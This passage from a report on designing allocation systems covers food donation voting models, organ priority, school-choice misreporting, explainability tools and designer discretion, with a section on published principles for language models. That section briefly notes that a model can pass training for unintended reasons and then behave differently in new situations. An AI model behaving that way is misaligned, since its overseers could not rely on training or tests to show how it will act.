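This test favours the random weights because it grades every method against the drawn rankings, which only the random-weights method tries to satisfy. The match rates are better evidence of what changed. The unweighted method matched all types at equal rates, and the fixed scores matched them at unequal rates. The random weights fell in between, so unpopular types had a better chance than under the fixed scores. The random weights represent minority opinions better, but unlike a written score, they can give two patients with identical records different priority by luck,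 as when a system draws one ballot at random.

### Personal models for a food programme

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh food donation programme, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to charities. Its dispatchers chose the charity for each donation, and each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever charity was convenient, and 20% of the charities ended up with 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping the programme's stakeholders design a replacement for this process. *WeBuildAI* (2019) describes the result, a virtual democracy with the Borda count as its fixed voting rule.

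The researchers built models for three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. The models used features that stakeholders had mentioned in earlier interviews, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area a charity serves, and the number of weeks since it last received a donation.

Participants could build a model in two ways. In the first session, each answered 40 to 50 comparisons between two charities, and software estimated the weights behind the answers. In the second, participants wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to different levels of each feature. They tried their rules on a few comparisons and adjusted the points. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the software could retrain their learned models.

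Writing a rule helped some people notice their inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large charities and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing the rule that size shouldn't matter.

Fifteen participants stayed long enough to choose between their two models. They answered 50 new comparisons, and the researchers showed them how well each model had predicted the answers and where the two disagreed. The researchers labelled the models only X and Y so that nobody would favour a method for its own sake. Ten people chose the trained model and five chose their own rule. The other eight had left by then, and the final system used their trained models to vote without this check.

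Among the 14 people with complete results, the trained models correctly predicted an average of 83% of answers and the written rules 78%. The comparison slightly favours the trained models, because many participants had updated them last. The trained models' accuracy also varied between people. One volunteer's trained model predicted only 56% of her answers, little better than chance, while her written rule predicted 80%.

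Five people chose their own rules over trained models. One of them, who ran a shelter and food pantry, kept his written rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, not case-by-case decisions. The other four felt that their rules weighed the important features better and left out the unimportant ones.

The two methods also brought out different priorities in the same person. When one staff member compared charities, she focused on practical matters such as travel time, but the rule she wrote gave more weight to poverty and income. She eventually chose the trained model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Offering only one method would have captured only one of these views. The strongest feature of this design is that it let her see both and decide for herself.

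### How many votes each model gets

The Borda count does not determine how much weight each voter's ranking should have. All but one of the participants thought this should depend on the voter's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They favoured staff because staff ran the operation and knew the most about it.

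The researchers adopted these averages and divided each group's votes equally among its members. There were only three staff members, so each staff member's model had about 15 votes out of 100, while each recipient organisation's model had three. An equal split between the four groups would have nearly halved the staff's share.

The division of votes is the least visible choice in the design. The voting rule is well known, and 15 of the 23 participants chose the model that voted for them, but the researchers divided the votes by averaging the opinions of a small group. The average is itself an aggregation rule, and they could have used another, such as the median. They did at least ask the participants, whereas a designer who gave every model one vote would also have decided how to divide the votes, but without consulting anyone.

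### Results in Pittsburgh

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018, with 380 eligible charities. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every charity gets the same number of donations and 100 when one charity gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of charities | About 5% | About 20% |
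| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The median distance fell, although the staff had feared that fairer allocation would mean longer drives. The more even distribution is weak evidence that the models were applying people's priorities, since choosing charities at random produced a Gini index of only 32. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because neither the dispatchers nor the random choices favoured them. However, a simulation on old records can't show whether the charities would have accepted the food or volunteers would have made the trips.

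In interviews, all participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight said they viewed the organisation more positively or sympathised more with its difficulties. One volunteer trusted it less after learning that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, though she still considered the algorithm fair. A donor trusted the system partly because he had got to know the researchers, which may not apply to people who took no part in the project.

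The researchers built the system into software that 412 Food Rescue already used. The system would show a dispatcher the top 12 charities for each donation and let the dispatcher choose. In 2019, the next step was still to put it into daily use. In his 2026 lecture, Procaccia, one of the researchers, still described it as a decision support tool and presented its performance on historical data. It is unclear whether dispatchers ever relied on it for real deliveries.

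### Written principles for language models

Language model developers now publish long documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026.

These documents can use broader terms than a conventional rule set. Software that allocates lungs needs a formula for urgency, but a language model has already learned from human writing roughly what people mean by honesty or harm. Anthropic therefore expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. The developer sets the principles, but much of their meaning comes from the model's training.

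OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from defaults. Users and developers can change the defaults, such as the model's tone, but not the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions meant to prevent catastrophic risks, physical harm and lawbreaking. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, under a strict priority order much like the old one for allocating donor lungs. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been root, system, developer, user and guideline.

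The defaults avoid some problems of aggregation because a language model can answer one user bluntly and another gently, whereas two patients can't both receive the same kidney. The developer needs a collective decision only for the hard rules and the defaults themselves. The defaults still matter because people who state no preference get them.

Anthropic's constitution relies more on explanation. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the document moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that OpenAI writes its document mainly for people, whereas Anthropic addresses its 84 pages primarily to Claude. Azar also reports that Anthropic uses the constitution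 to produce artificial training data and to rank responses. A written document that guides the ranking partly replaces annotators' own preferences in training a reward model.

Training can also make some written rules unnecessary. OpenAI once told its models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this in training. In August 2026, it removed guidance meant for models that predated step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI does not expect values to become redundant in the same way, because greater intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

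### Public input into the principles

Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. The company also collects public comments through feedback forms and a programme called Collective Alignment. In September 2025 it clarified several passages in response to input from that programme.

Lee and colleagues call this kind of arrangement mediated participation. People's views inform the designers, who keep control of the result. Participation in the Pittsburgh system was direct, because each person's model cast votes. Mediated participation lets staff reject proposals that are harmful or contradict the rest of the document, and it works for questions that are hard to express as a choice between two options. But a public comment has no fixed weight, so an outsider who reads the revised text cannot calculate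 how it would have changed if twice as many people had objected.

Publishing the rules has an advantage over learning everything from ratings. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people could not debate where the limits should be, and the model would in effect set them.

### From a principle to a decision

People who agree on a principle often disagree about how to apply it. The staff of 412 Food Rescue shared a mission, but some favoured medium-sized charities and others large ones. Language models have the same problem. If a food programme told two models to send food where the need is greatest, one might reasonably choose the charity in the poorest area and the other the charity that had waited longest.

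OpenAI lists such ambiguities among its reasons for revising the Model Spec, and it uses worked examples to narrow the possible readings. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer gives a plan, while the rejected one first raises ethical questions about the business. The example illustrates a principle about assuming good intentions. A reader could accept that principle and still prefer the rejected answer, so whoever picks the examples decides part of what the principle means.

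Training can introduce further differences. OpenAI warns that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document. In March 2026, OpenAI published test scenarios that cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible. It reports that newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent policies.

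Tests are useful even when software follows its principles exactly. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* gives the example of a smart home programmed with the principle of double effect, part of which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers assigned −1 to having the lights on, because of the electricity, and +10 to people being safe. When a fire broke out at night in the model, people needed light to leave the house. Because the lights were both a slightly bad effect and the means of escape, the software ruled out the evacuation, even though its total value was +9.

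The designers had written every number and rule themselves and still missed the problem, so they argue that a stakeholder's approval of the written rules is not enough. A hybrid design that learned the −1 from people's choices would have failed in the same way, because the number was reasonable for a small drawback but the rule made any negative number a prohibition.

### From choices back to principles

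A designer can also start with people's choices and look for written principles that explain them. One way is to have a language model suggest principles, test how many recorded choices each one reproduces, and keep the most successful. These principles are short enough for people to read and dispute, unlike thousands of separate judgements, but several principles may fit the same data.

For the kidney survey, one candidate principle is to prefer the younger patient, then the lighter drinker, then the one without cancer. It matches the survey's overall ranking on 27 of the 28 pairs of patient types. The exception is a 70-year-old light drinker without cancer against a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer. The principle ranks the younger patient first, while the fitted scores predict that about 66% of people would choose the older one.

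A second principle is to count how many of the three advantages each patient has and break ties by age and then by drinking. This principle reproduces the ranking for all 28 pairs.

Adding a new feature can make the two principles diverge further. Consider two light drinkers, a 30-year-old with skin cancer in remission and a 70-year-old without skin cancer. Both principles favour the younger patient. Now suppose having dependants counts as a fourth advantage, and only the older patient has any. The first principle still favours the younger patient if age comes first, but the second now favours the older patient, who has three advantages to the younger patient's two.

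The original answers can't show which principle people would accept here, because nobody compared patients with and without dependants. A designer who keeps the first principle because it is simpler, or the second because it fits better, makes that choice for them. It would be better to show people both principles and the cases where they conflict, as the Pittsburgh researchers did when a participant's two models disagreed.

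## What stakeholders can see and understand

People call an allocation system transparent when it has any of four different properties:

- Publication: the designers make the procedure public.
- Prediction: a person can work out what the procedure will do in a given case.
- Explanation: a person can learn which facts led to a particular result.
- Justification: the reason offered for the result is a good reason to decide that way.

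A system can be transparent without being understandable, and its decisions can be explained without being justified. For example, a hospital could publish thousands of lines of code that no patient can follow, or a clerk could truthfully explain that a patient missed a kidney because the list was in alphabetical order. *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance* (Boehmer, 2024) distinguishes more broadly between transparency in process, which usually means publishing the code and data, and transparency in rationale, which means that people understand why the system decided as it did.

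| | Deferred acceptance | Written point score | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Easy, since the steps fit on a page | Easy | Possible, but few people could read a complex model |
| Prediction | Requires everyone else's list | Patients can calculate their own scores, but their rank depends on other patients | Usually requires running the software |
| Explanation | Someone with higher priority took the place | The points for each criterion | The weights, if the model is a weighted sum, and otherwise an approximation |
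| Justification | Requires a defence of the priorities | Requires a defence of the weights | Requires a defence of the judgements it learned from and how it combines them |

Whichever design is used, somebody has to justify the priorities it applies. The other three properties depend partly on how people interpret the information they get. Researchers have studied this most closely for games.

### Applicants who misreport when honesty is safe

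Applicants can safely report their true preferences under deferred acceptance, but researchers can't easily check whether they do, because researchers rarely know what those preferences are.

*"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, examines a case where misreported preferences could be detected. In 2014, Israeli psychology departments began using a form of deferred acceptance to fill their graduate programmes. Some programmes offered places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The scholarships were prestigious and came with no conditions, and the departments never saw the rankings, so almost everyone should have ranked the funded version higher.

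Applicants received emails and letters from the matching system advising them to rank honestly and warning that a false list could only hurt them. The same advice was on its website, and applicants who ranked only the funded or only the unfunded version of a programme saw an alert. Even so, on 137 (19.5%) of the 704 lists that included an unfunded place at a programme with scholarships, the applicant ranked that place above the funded version or left the funded version out. The true rate of misreporting may be higher, because the researchers could detect only this one kind. When asked why, applicants most often said that they had little chance of funding or that they hoped to improve their chances of admission, but neither is a reason to misreport under this procedure.

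American medical students make similar mistakes. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) recruited 1,714 of them just after they had ranked real hospital training programmes under a strategyproof procedure. The researchers told the students that the same procedure would apply and asked them to rank five imaginary programmes, each worth a gift card of a different value. To maximise their expected payment, the students only had to list the programmes in order of value, but 23.3% did not. Those students earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the others, partly because students with low assigned test scores both misreported more and had worse chances of getting a valuable programme.

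Parents also often misreport their preferences. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), groups of 18 people competed for 18 places at seven schools, with £55 for getting their top choice. Only 26% of parents and 22% of students ranked the schools honestly under deferred acceptance, although 88% of all participants passed quizzes on how their procedure worked. These rates are not comparable with the Israeli one, because the researchers set the value of every school and could detect any departure from the true order.

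Many false preference lists do no harm. Freer and colleagues found that misreporting under deferred acceptance never helped the person doing it and rarely changed the result. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* that 11% of college applicants in Hungary passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of those choices affected the outcome, at an average cost of $6,600.

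Some people may also misreport their preferences for reasons that the theory leaves out. Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out that an applicant who dreads missing their first choice might rank a safer option first to avoid disappointment. But misunderstanding probably accounts for much of the misreporting, and explaining the procedure more fully doesn't necessarily correct it.

*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 542 people each received one of five descriptions of the procedure, none of which advised them how to rank. One group learned the traditional steps and practised them on screen. At the end of the training, 76% of this group worked out a complete result correctly at the first attempt. But the group averaged only 56% on a test of whether they understood that ranking honestly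 was safe, while people who had learned almost nothing about the procedure averaged 54%.

A shorter description worked better. It told each participant that the others' lists determine a menu of prizes they could get, and that they receive whichever prize on the menu they ranked highest. In the earlier school example, Ben's and Cal's lists leave Ana a menu of Y and Z. Her own list can't add X, so she gains nothing by ranking the schools dishonestly. People who read a description like this averaged 71% on the test.

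Better understanding changed behaviour only modestly. On average, people ranked honestly 59% of the time with the menu description and 48% with almost no information. However, most people who scored above roughly 75–80% on the test ranked honestly at least 80% of the time. A one-sentence description of the menu may therefore be more useful to a school system than a page explaining rounds and rejections.

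These results weaken the main argument for games, which is that stakeholders state their own preferences. If a fifth of the lists don't match what people want, the outcome will fit the lists better than it fits people's actual preferences. Still, deferred acceptance protects people who don't understand it from rivals who do, because those rivals can't gain by misstating their preferences.

### Published rules that people cannot follow

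Public rules can be hard to follow even when no one has a reason to misreport. Boehmer's example is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Suppose ten residents have $100,000 to spend. Six approve a playground and a sports pitch, at $50,000 each, and the other four approve a $40,000 library extension. The usual method funds the most popular projects first, so the whole budget goes to the six residents' projects and the other four get nothing.

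A newer method, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each resident control of an equal part of the budget, here $10,000. The six can pay for the playground or the pitch but not both, because either one leaves them only $10,000. The four can pay for the library, so the result is fairer to the minority. The basic idea is easy to grasp, but the details are intricate. As Boehmer notes, a rejected project might have won if one of its supporters had not voted. Few people could check the result of a real city vote by hand.

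His remedy is to publish evidence about the result that people can check without following the calculation. In the example, the city would show that each of the six paid $8,333 for the playground, that each of the four paid $10,000 for the library, and that the pitch's supporters didn't have enough left to fund it. It could also say how close each project came to a different result.

Short written rules can also mislead, as they did with the smart home that would not evacuate during a fire. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, the home's designers recommend testing specific requirements, such as evacuating in every fire, day or night. Such tests could also help stakeholders, who may find it easier to judge what a system does in a fire than to foresee the effects of a formula.

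A procedure can also be fair by its own standard and still miss something that people care about. Suppose two housemates each divide 100 points between a desk and a lamp. One gives the desk 60 and the lamp 40, and the other gives each 50. If the first gets the desk and the second gets the lamp, each gets at least half the total value by their own scoring, and neither prefers the other's item. But the first might gladly give up the desk on learning that the second works from home, which would come out in a conversation but isn't recorded in the points.

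*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites two studies of procedures of this kind from the users' perspective. A 2017 study by Lee and Baykal compared how fair people found divisions made with an algorithm and divisions made by discussion. A 2019 study by Lee, Jain and colleagues examined transparency and outcome control as ways to make algorithmic division fairer. Transparency could show the housemates how their points led to the result, but they would need outcome control to swap the desk for the lamp.

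### What a learned model's explanation leaves out

Weighted sums are the easiest learned models to explain. The stakeholder in the earlier food example had a weight of 1 on a charity's need and 0.5 on the time since its last delivery. On the model's scales, an increase in waiting time therefore counts half as much as an equal increase in need. Anyone who sees the weights can calculate a score and object to this trade-off.

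The weights do not show why the person chose as they did. If the charities in the survey that had waited longest were also the smallest, the weight on waiting may partly reflect sympathy for small charities. In a virtual democracy, a full explanation must also cover how the models' votes were combined, since a charity may not get a delivery even though several models ranked it first.

More complex models have no such list of weights, so developers often use a second program to approximate them. LIME, a popular one, fits a weighted sum that closely matches the model around a single case. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, object that the weights change from case to case, because a straight line can follow a curve near one point but not everywhere.

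Suppose a model multiplies a charity's need by the number of weeks it has waited. Charity A has a need of 0.2 and has waited eight weeks, so it scores 1.6. Charity B has a need of 0.8 and has waited one week, so it scores 0.8. For A, raising need by 0.1 would add 0.8 points and another week would add 0.2. For B, the same changes would add 0.1 and 0.8. A's manager would conclude that the score depends mostly on need, B's manager would conclude that it depends mostly on waiting time, and neither would learn that the model multiplies the two.

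SHAP, another popular program, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. It treats the features as the players and averages what each contributes over every order in which they could be added. Suppose it compares B with a typical charity that has a need of 0.5, has waited four weeks and so scores 2.0. Changing need to B's value adds 1.2 points if done first but only 0.3 if done second, for an average of 0.75. By the same method, B's short wait lowers its score by 1.95 points. Together, the two figures account for the 1.2 points by which B scores below the typical charity, but they depend on which charity the designer treats as typical.

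Such approximations can still be useful. From one, B's manager learns that one more week of waiting would have doubled the charity's score. But the approximation does not justify multiplying need by waiting time, or counting waiting time at all.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Babic and colleagues argue that this gap matters more than the technical flaws. They start from a philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John thinks he may have a blood-borne disease and donates blood to have it tested. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have seen his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

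Babic and colleagues then imagine Tom, a patient whom software has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A program like LIME is meant to show Tom what led to his ranking, but it describes a simpler model built afterwards, so it doesn't supply a motivating reason. It doesn't supply a normative reason either, because it is designed to find the closest approximation, not moral considerations. Babic and colleagues think Tom needs a moral argument about how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how he compares with the other patients.

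Some researchers conclude that people can trust a reliable system whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody understands how it works. Doctors, for example, prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Similarly, an appeal court examines the reasons in a judge's written opinion without trying to discover what motivated the judge.

Babic and colleagues describe an allocation algorithm that weighs all the right factors but also reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding a system can make people trust it less, but it also shows why people need to understand the system. A hospital could give most of the affected patients a respectable medical reason for their place in the queue, and those patients would never learn that their cars had counted against them. Babic and colleagues accept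 that decision makers can produce false justifications, but they think a stated reason at least gives critics something to examine.

Part of the justification they want for Tom is also a claim about how the software works. They suggest that his race and religion should never enter the calculation, and nobody can assure him that they didn't without knowing what the software used. Testers could run the same patient through the system twice, changing only one fact, without opening the model. But they would detect the influence of something like red sports cars only if they thought to test for it. The comparison with courts also has limits, since a judge with money at stake in a case has to step aside, however good the written opinion would have been.

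Much of the argument still holds despite the reply. An accurate explanation can show that a reason is bad without making it any better. Tom needs a moral argument for his place and enough information to check that it matches what the software did.

A further objection to learned preferences comes from Babic and colleagues, who argue that a majority's judgement does not make a decision right, since a whole population can agree on something as wrong as slavery. If they are right, telling Tom that most people would have ranked him low does not justify his place. A defender of virtual democracy could answer that a fair vote justifies it. Babic and colleagues allow that a justification may appeal to the process, the outcome or both.

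### Justifying a vote step by step

A designer who appeals to a fair vote still has to defend the voting rule. One way is to start from axioms that stakeholders accept and show that they lead to the result. Take the seven ballots from the start of the report, on which three people rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A and two rank C > B > A. Four axioms are enough to show that B should win:

- the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike;
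- two exactly opposite ballots cancel out, so that on their own they produce a tie between all the options;
- if two groups vote separately and share at least one winner, the shared winners are the winners when the groups vote together;
- an option that everyone ranks first is the only winner.

The argument takes four steps:

1. Two of the A > B > C ballots cancel the two C > B > A ballots. The winner therefore depends on the other three, which are one A > B > C and two B > C > A.
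2. Add two imaginary ballots, C > A > B and B > A > C. They are exact opposites, so they don't change the winner.
3. Of these five ballots, A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B form a cycle in which every option comes first, second and third once. Equal treatment makes this group a tie.
4. The other two ballots, B > C > A and B > A > C, both rank B first. B therefore wins among the five, and so among the original seven.

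Someone who wants A to win has to reject one of the axioms. Plurality chooses A and violates the second axiom. If one person votes A > B > C and another votes C > B > A, A and C tie under plurality and B loses. The disagreement is then about whether a second choice should count for anything, which people can argue about without knowing any voting theory.

Software can now search for arguments like this. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) describes a move from justifications written by hand to automated ones with clear steps. Babic and colleagues doubt that justification should be automated, because a machine can't settle which values to adopt. The two views are compatible if software finds the steps and people decide whether to accept the axioms.

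A proof may still fail to satisfy everyone. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) considers people who each accept a decision only if it obeys their own favourite axiom. Even a rule chosen to satisfy as many of them as possible may make decisions that only one person accepts. The usual justifications also reveal all the ballots, which could be awkward in a food programme where everyone knows everyone else. And if learned models cast the ballots, the proof shows only that the rule combined their predictions properly, not that the predictions were right.

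### What a UK sample said about livers

Many people may care less about explanations than philosophers do. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues recruited 200 people in the UK through Prolific, an online survey platform, and asked them about using AI to decide who gets a donated liver. Of the 172 who passed both attention checks, 69.2% found the idea acceptable.

The participants divided 100 points among five qualities in a decision maker. Accuracy came first on average, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. They were split on how to build the system:

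| Preferred design | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Trained on past human decisions | 40.7% |
| Programmed with specific objectives | 34.9% |
| Neutral | 24.4% |

The lead for trained systems is about ten people. The researchers estimated a margin of error of 7 percentage points for a sample of this size, so the survey shows no clear winner. But most respondents wanted a safeguard, with 87.2% saying a transplant committee should be able to override the software.

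This was a pilot study, and its online sample left out people without internet access or time for surveys. The researchers describe the answers as fairly intuitive rather than considered. They also asked whether AI was acceptable but did not offer a human alternative, which may have made the answers more favourable. Of the participants, 10.5% said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI helped allocate them. That is a small minority, but a fall in donations of that size would lead to more deaths.

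Although interpretability ranked low, people might still object to a decision made without a reason. A patient might not care how a model works but still want a good argument for being placed near the bottom of the list. The survey also doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up for a system they could understand.

### How to compare a written rule with a learned model

None of these studies tests whether people understand a published rule better than a learned model, though it seems obvious that they do. A fair experiment would randomly assign stakeholders to receive either a written point score or a learned model with its usual explanation. The two systems should make the same decisions in nearly every case, because otherwise people might claim to understand whichever one gave results they liked. A third group should learn almost nothing about either system, as in the study by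 Gonczarowski and colleagues, to show how well people do by common sense alone.

Participants could then predict which of two new patients would rank higher and say what would have to change to reverse the order. The researchers could also plant a fault, such as a penalty for red sports cars, and see who finds it. If the readers of the written rule did clearly better, that would be good evidence for publishing rules. If the learned model were a weighted sum of three or four features, the two groups might perform about equally well, because both would be reading the same kind of formula.

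The experiment should also give people something to gain or lose by acting on what they have learned. Most participants in the school choice experiment passed a quiz on the procedure and then submitted a false list.

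## How much influence passes to the designers

In top-down designs, the designers fix the goal and the stakeholders act within it. Critics object that designers can publish every detail of such a system and still give the people it affects no say in its purpose. Defenders can reply that bottom-up designs leave just as much to the designers, but in choices that fewer people examine.

### Who sets the goal

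In Feeding America's auctions, a food bank can choose how much to bid for a truckload, but it cannot use its bids to express the view that poor areas should get bigger budgets. Shirali and colleagues point out that standard allocation systems share this limit because the designer alone sets the objective. Someone who would accept less food for a more equal division cannot express that preference.

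Their remedy is to ask participants about the objective too. The designer lists possible objectives, such as the value of one's own share and the inequality between shares. Participants report how much they value each item and how much weight they put on each objective. From these reports, the software calculates how satisfied each participant would be with any allocation, and it picks the one with the highest total satisfaction.

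For inequality, they use a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. With two participants, each one's satisfaction is:

v = u − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the other is behind)

Here u is the value of the participant's own share, α measures how much they dislike being behind, and β measures how much they dislike being ahead. Suppose two food pantries, North and South, value two loads as follows.

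| | Bread | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 6 |
| South | 4 | 5 |

A designer who maximises total value gives both loads to North, for a total of 16. If North has a β of 0.1 and South has an α of 0.2, each point by which North is ahead lowers total satisfaction by 0.3 points. Giving the vegetables to South lowers the total value to 15 but cuts the gap from 16 points to 5. Total satisfaction rises from 11.2 to 13.5, so South gets the vegetables. North keeps the bread, because moving it would lose more value than the smaller gap would add in satisfaction.

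The change loses 1 point by the designer's original measure but gains 2.3 by the participants' own. Shirali and colleagues proved that the worst possible loss grows roughly in proportion to how much people dislike inequality. As a share of the total, it does not grow with the number of participants. By contrast, earlier research found that fairness rules imposed from above, such as a ban on any division that leaves someone envying another's share, can cause losses that grow with the number of participants until they consume most of the total value.

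Individuals can still lose heavily. In the example, North's share falls from 16 to 10. In the worst case with n people, someone who would have received nearly everything ends up with about 1/n of it, even if everyone dislikes inequality only slightly.

The proposal gives participants real influence over the goal, but the designer still writes the list of objectives and decides how to add up the answers. A pantry manager who thinks food should go to whoever has waited longest can't say so unless waiting time is on the list. Shirali and colleagues keep the list short because this lets them calculate the best allocation and prove limits on the losses. They describe the work as a theoretical proof of concept and report no trial.

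### Choices along the pipeline

In a bottom-up design, the priorities come from people's answers, but the designers of the systems in earlier sections still had to make many other choices.

| Stage | What the designers choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whose answers to collect | The kidney survey used online workers, not patients or doctors |
| Questions | Which cases to compare and how to describe them | The Moral Machine left out the probability of harm |
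| Features | Which facts the model can use | The kidney researchers kept three features and dropped dependants, which came fourth |
| Model class | What kinds of preference the model can represent | A model with one average score per option can't represent two opposed camps |
| Summary | How to combine different people's models | The Pittsburgh researchers gave each staff member about five times the votes of a recipient organisation |
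| Override | Who can depart from the result, and how far | Pittsburgh dispatchers would choose from the top 12 charities |

Each of these choices can set priorities, even though none looks like a statement of them. If the screen lists 12 charities, for example, a dispatcher who dislikes long drives could pick the nearest every time. When OPTN raised the weight on placement efficiency in the lung score, a patient group objected within months, because the change was a number in a public policy. The length of a shortlist is much less likely to draw an organized objection.

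Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, groups such choices under three headings: standing (whose values count), measurement (how the system identifies those values) and aggregation (how it combines them). He argues that the designers can't settle these questions by consulting society's combined values, because there are no combined values until someone has settled the questions.

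Several answers to each question may be ethically defensible, and Baum points out that this makes abuse easy. Designers can choose whichever defensible option favours the outcome they want. Two reasonable options at each of the six stages in the table would make 64 possible systems. A designer could run all 64 on last year's records, keep the one whose results they prefer and give a respectable reason for every choice in it.

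Top-down designers can make this kind of selection too. OPTN's lung committee saw simulations of several sets of weights before the score took effect. But outsiders could compare the single list of weights that resulted with the committee's own survey, whereas checking a learned model for such selection would require a record of the versions its designers rejected. Designers could guard against the suspicion by publishing their choices for every stage before they collect any answers.

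People's answers still affect the result after the designers have fixed the pipeline, so the countercharge can also be overstated. If the workers in the kidney survey had favoured older patients, the scores would have too.

### When the features decide

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that most voting rules pick the same winner when the ballots come from one of the standard learned models. A designer who uses such a model therefore gains nothing by choosing between those rules. The model's features and form determine the result before any votes are counted.

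Removing a single feature can reverse a decision. Suppose a food programme records whether each charity serves a poor area and whether it is a long drive away. Stakeholders answer 100 comparisons, each between a charity in a poor area and a nearby one in a richer area.

| Location of the charity in the poor area | Comparisons | Times people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A long drive away | 80 | 25 (31%) |
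| Nearby | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Total | 100 | 39 (39%) |

A Thurstone–Mosteller model with both features assigns a weight of about 0.52 to serving a poor area and about −1.01 to a long drive. When the next delivery could go to either of two nearby charities, the software sends it to the one in the poor area, as most people wanted in that situation.

Now suppose the designers remove distance, perhaps because they believe that drivers' convenience shouldn't count, and refit the model to the same 100 answers. The only pattern left is that people chose the poor area 39 times out of 100, so its weight becomes −0.28 and the delivery goes to the richer area. Plurality, the Borda count and the Copeland rule all give the same result. Anyone who read the new model would conclude that the stakeholders prefer to help richer areas, even though none of them has changed an answer.

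The designers could have avoided the reversal by keeping distance in the model when fitting it and ignoring distance only when making decisions. The weight on serving a poor area would then have stayed at 0.52. Few stakeholders would know to ask which of the two methods the designers used.

Designers may also leave out a feature because it never occurred to them. *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, by Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, cites a study of how to select student volunteers for a conference. One participant suggested giving priority to students who needed a visa to travel, and remarked that organisers who had never needed one might not think of it.

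Asking stakeholders to propose the features helps with such oversights, but the designers still have discretion. Robertson and colleagues note that in both the volunteer study and the kidney survey, almost every proposed feature was very important to some people, while others thought it should never count. Somebody then has to decide how much opposition should exclude a feature.

### The language people must answer in

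Robertson and colleagues use the term "preference language" for the form in which people state their wishes. It consists of a set of options or features and a way to prioritize them, such as a ranking, a series of comparisons or a set of weights. In 2020 and 2021, they interviewed 27 people, mostly parents, about school choice in San Francisco and Oakland. Both cities used games in which families ranked schools, but the researchers also apply the lessons to learned models.

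Their first concern is expressiveness, the range of needs that people can communicate. A San Francisco parent could rank as many of the city's schools as they liked but could not say that none was acceptable. Robertson and Niloufar Salehi had already raised this problem in a 2020 paper, *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* According to Shirali and colleagues, that paper suggests that preferences can help promote justice if people can express them in more ways, including by saying what outcomes they think would be good for society.

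A ranking also doesn't show the reasons behind it. If few poor families apply to a well-resourced school across town, the district may assume they haven't heard of it and send leaflets, when they need a bus. The district may then count a high share of first-choice placements as a success, although for some families the first choice was only the least bad option.

The second concern is that taking part requires time and effort, so people with more time and better information can use the same form to greater effect. A single mother in Oakland took a week-long class to learn how to choose a school and apply. Parents found school tours the most useful source of information, but the tours often took place during working hours. Until recently, parents in San Francisco had to hand in their lists in person, and those who missed the deadline had worse chances.

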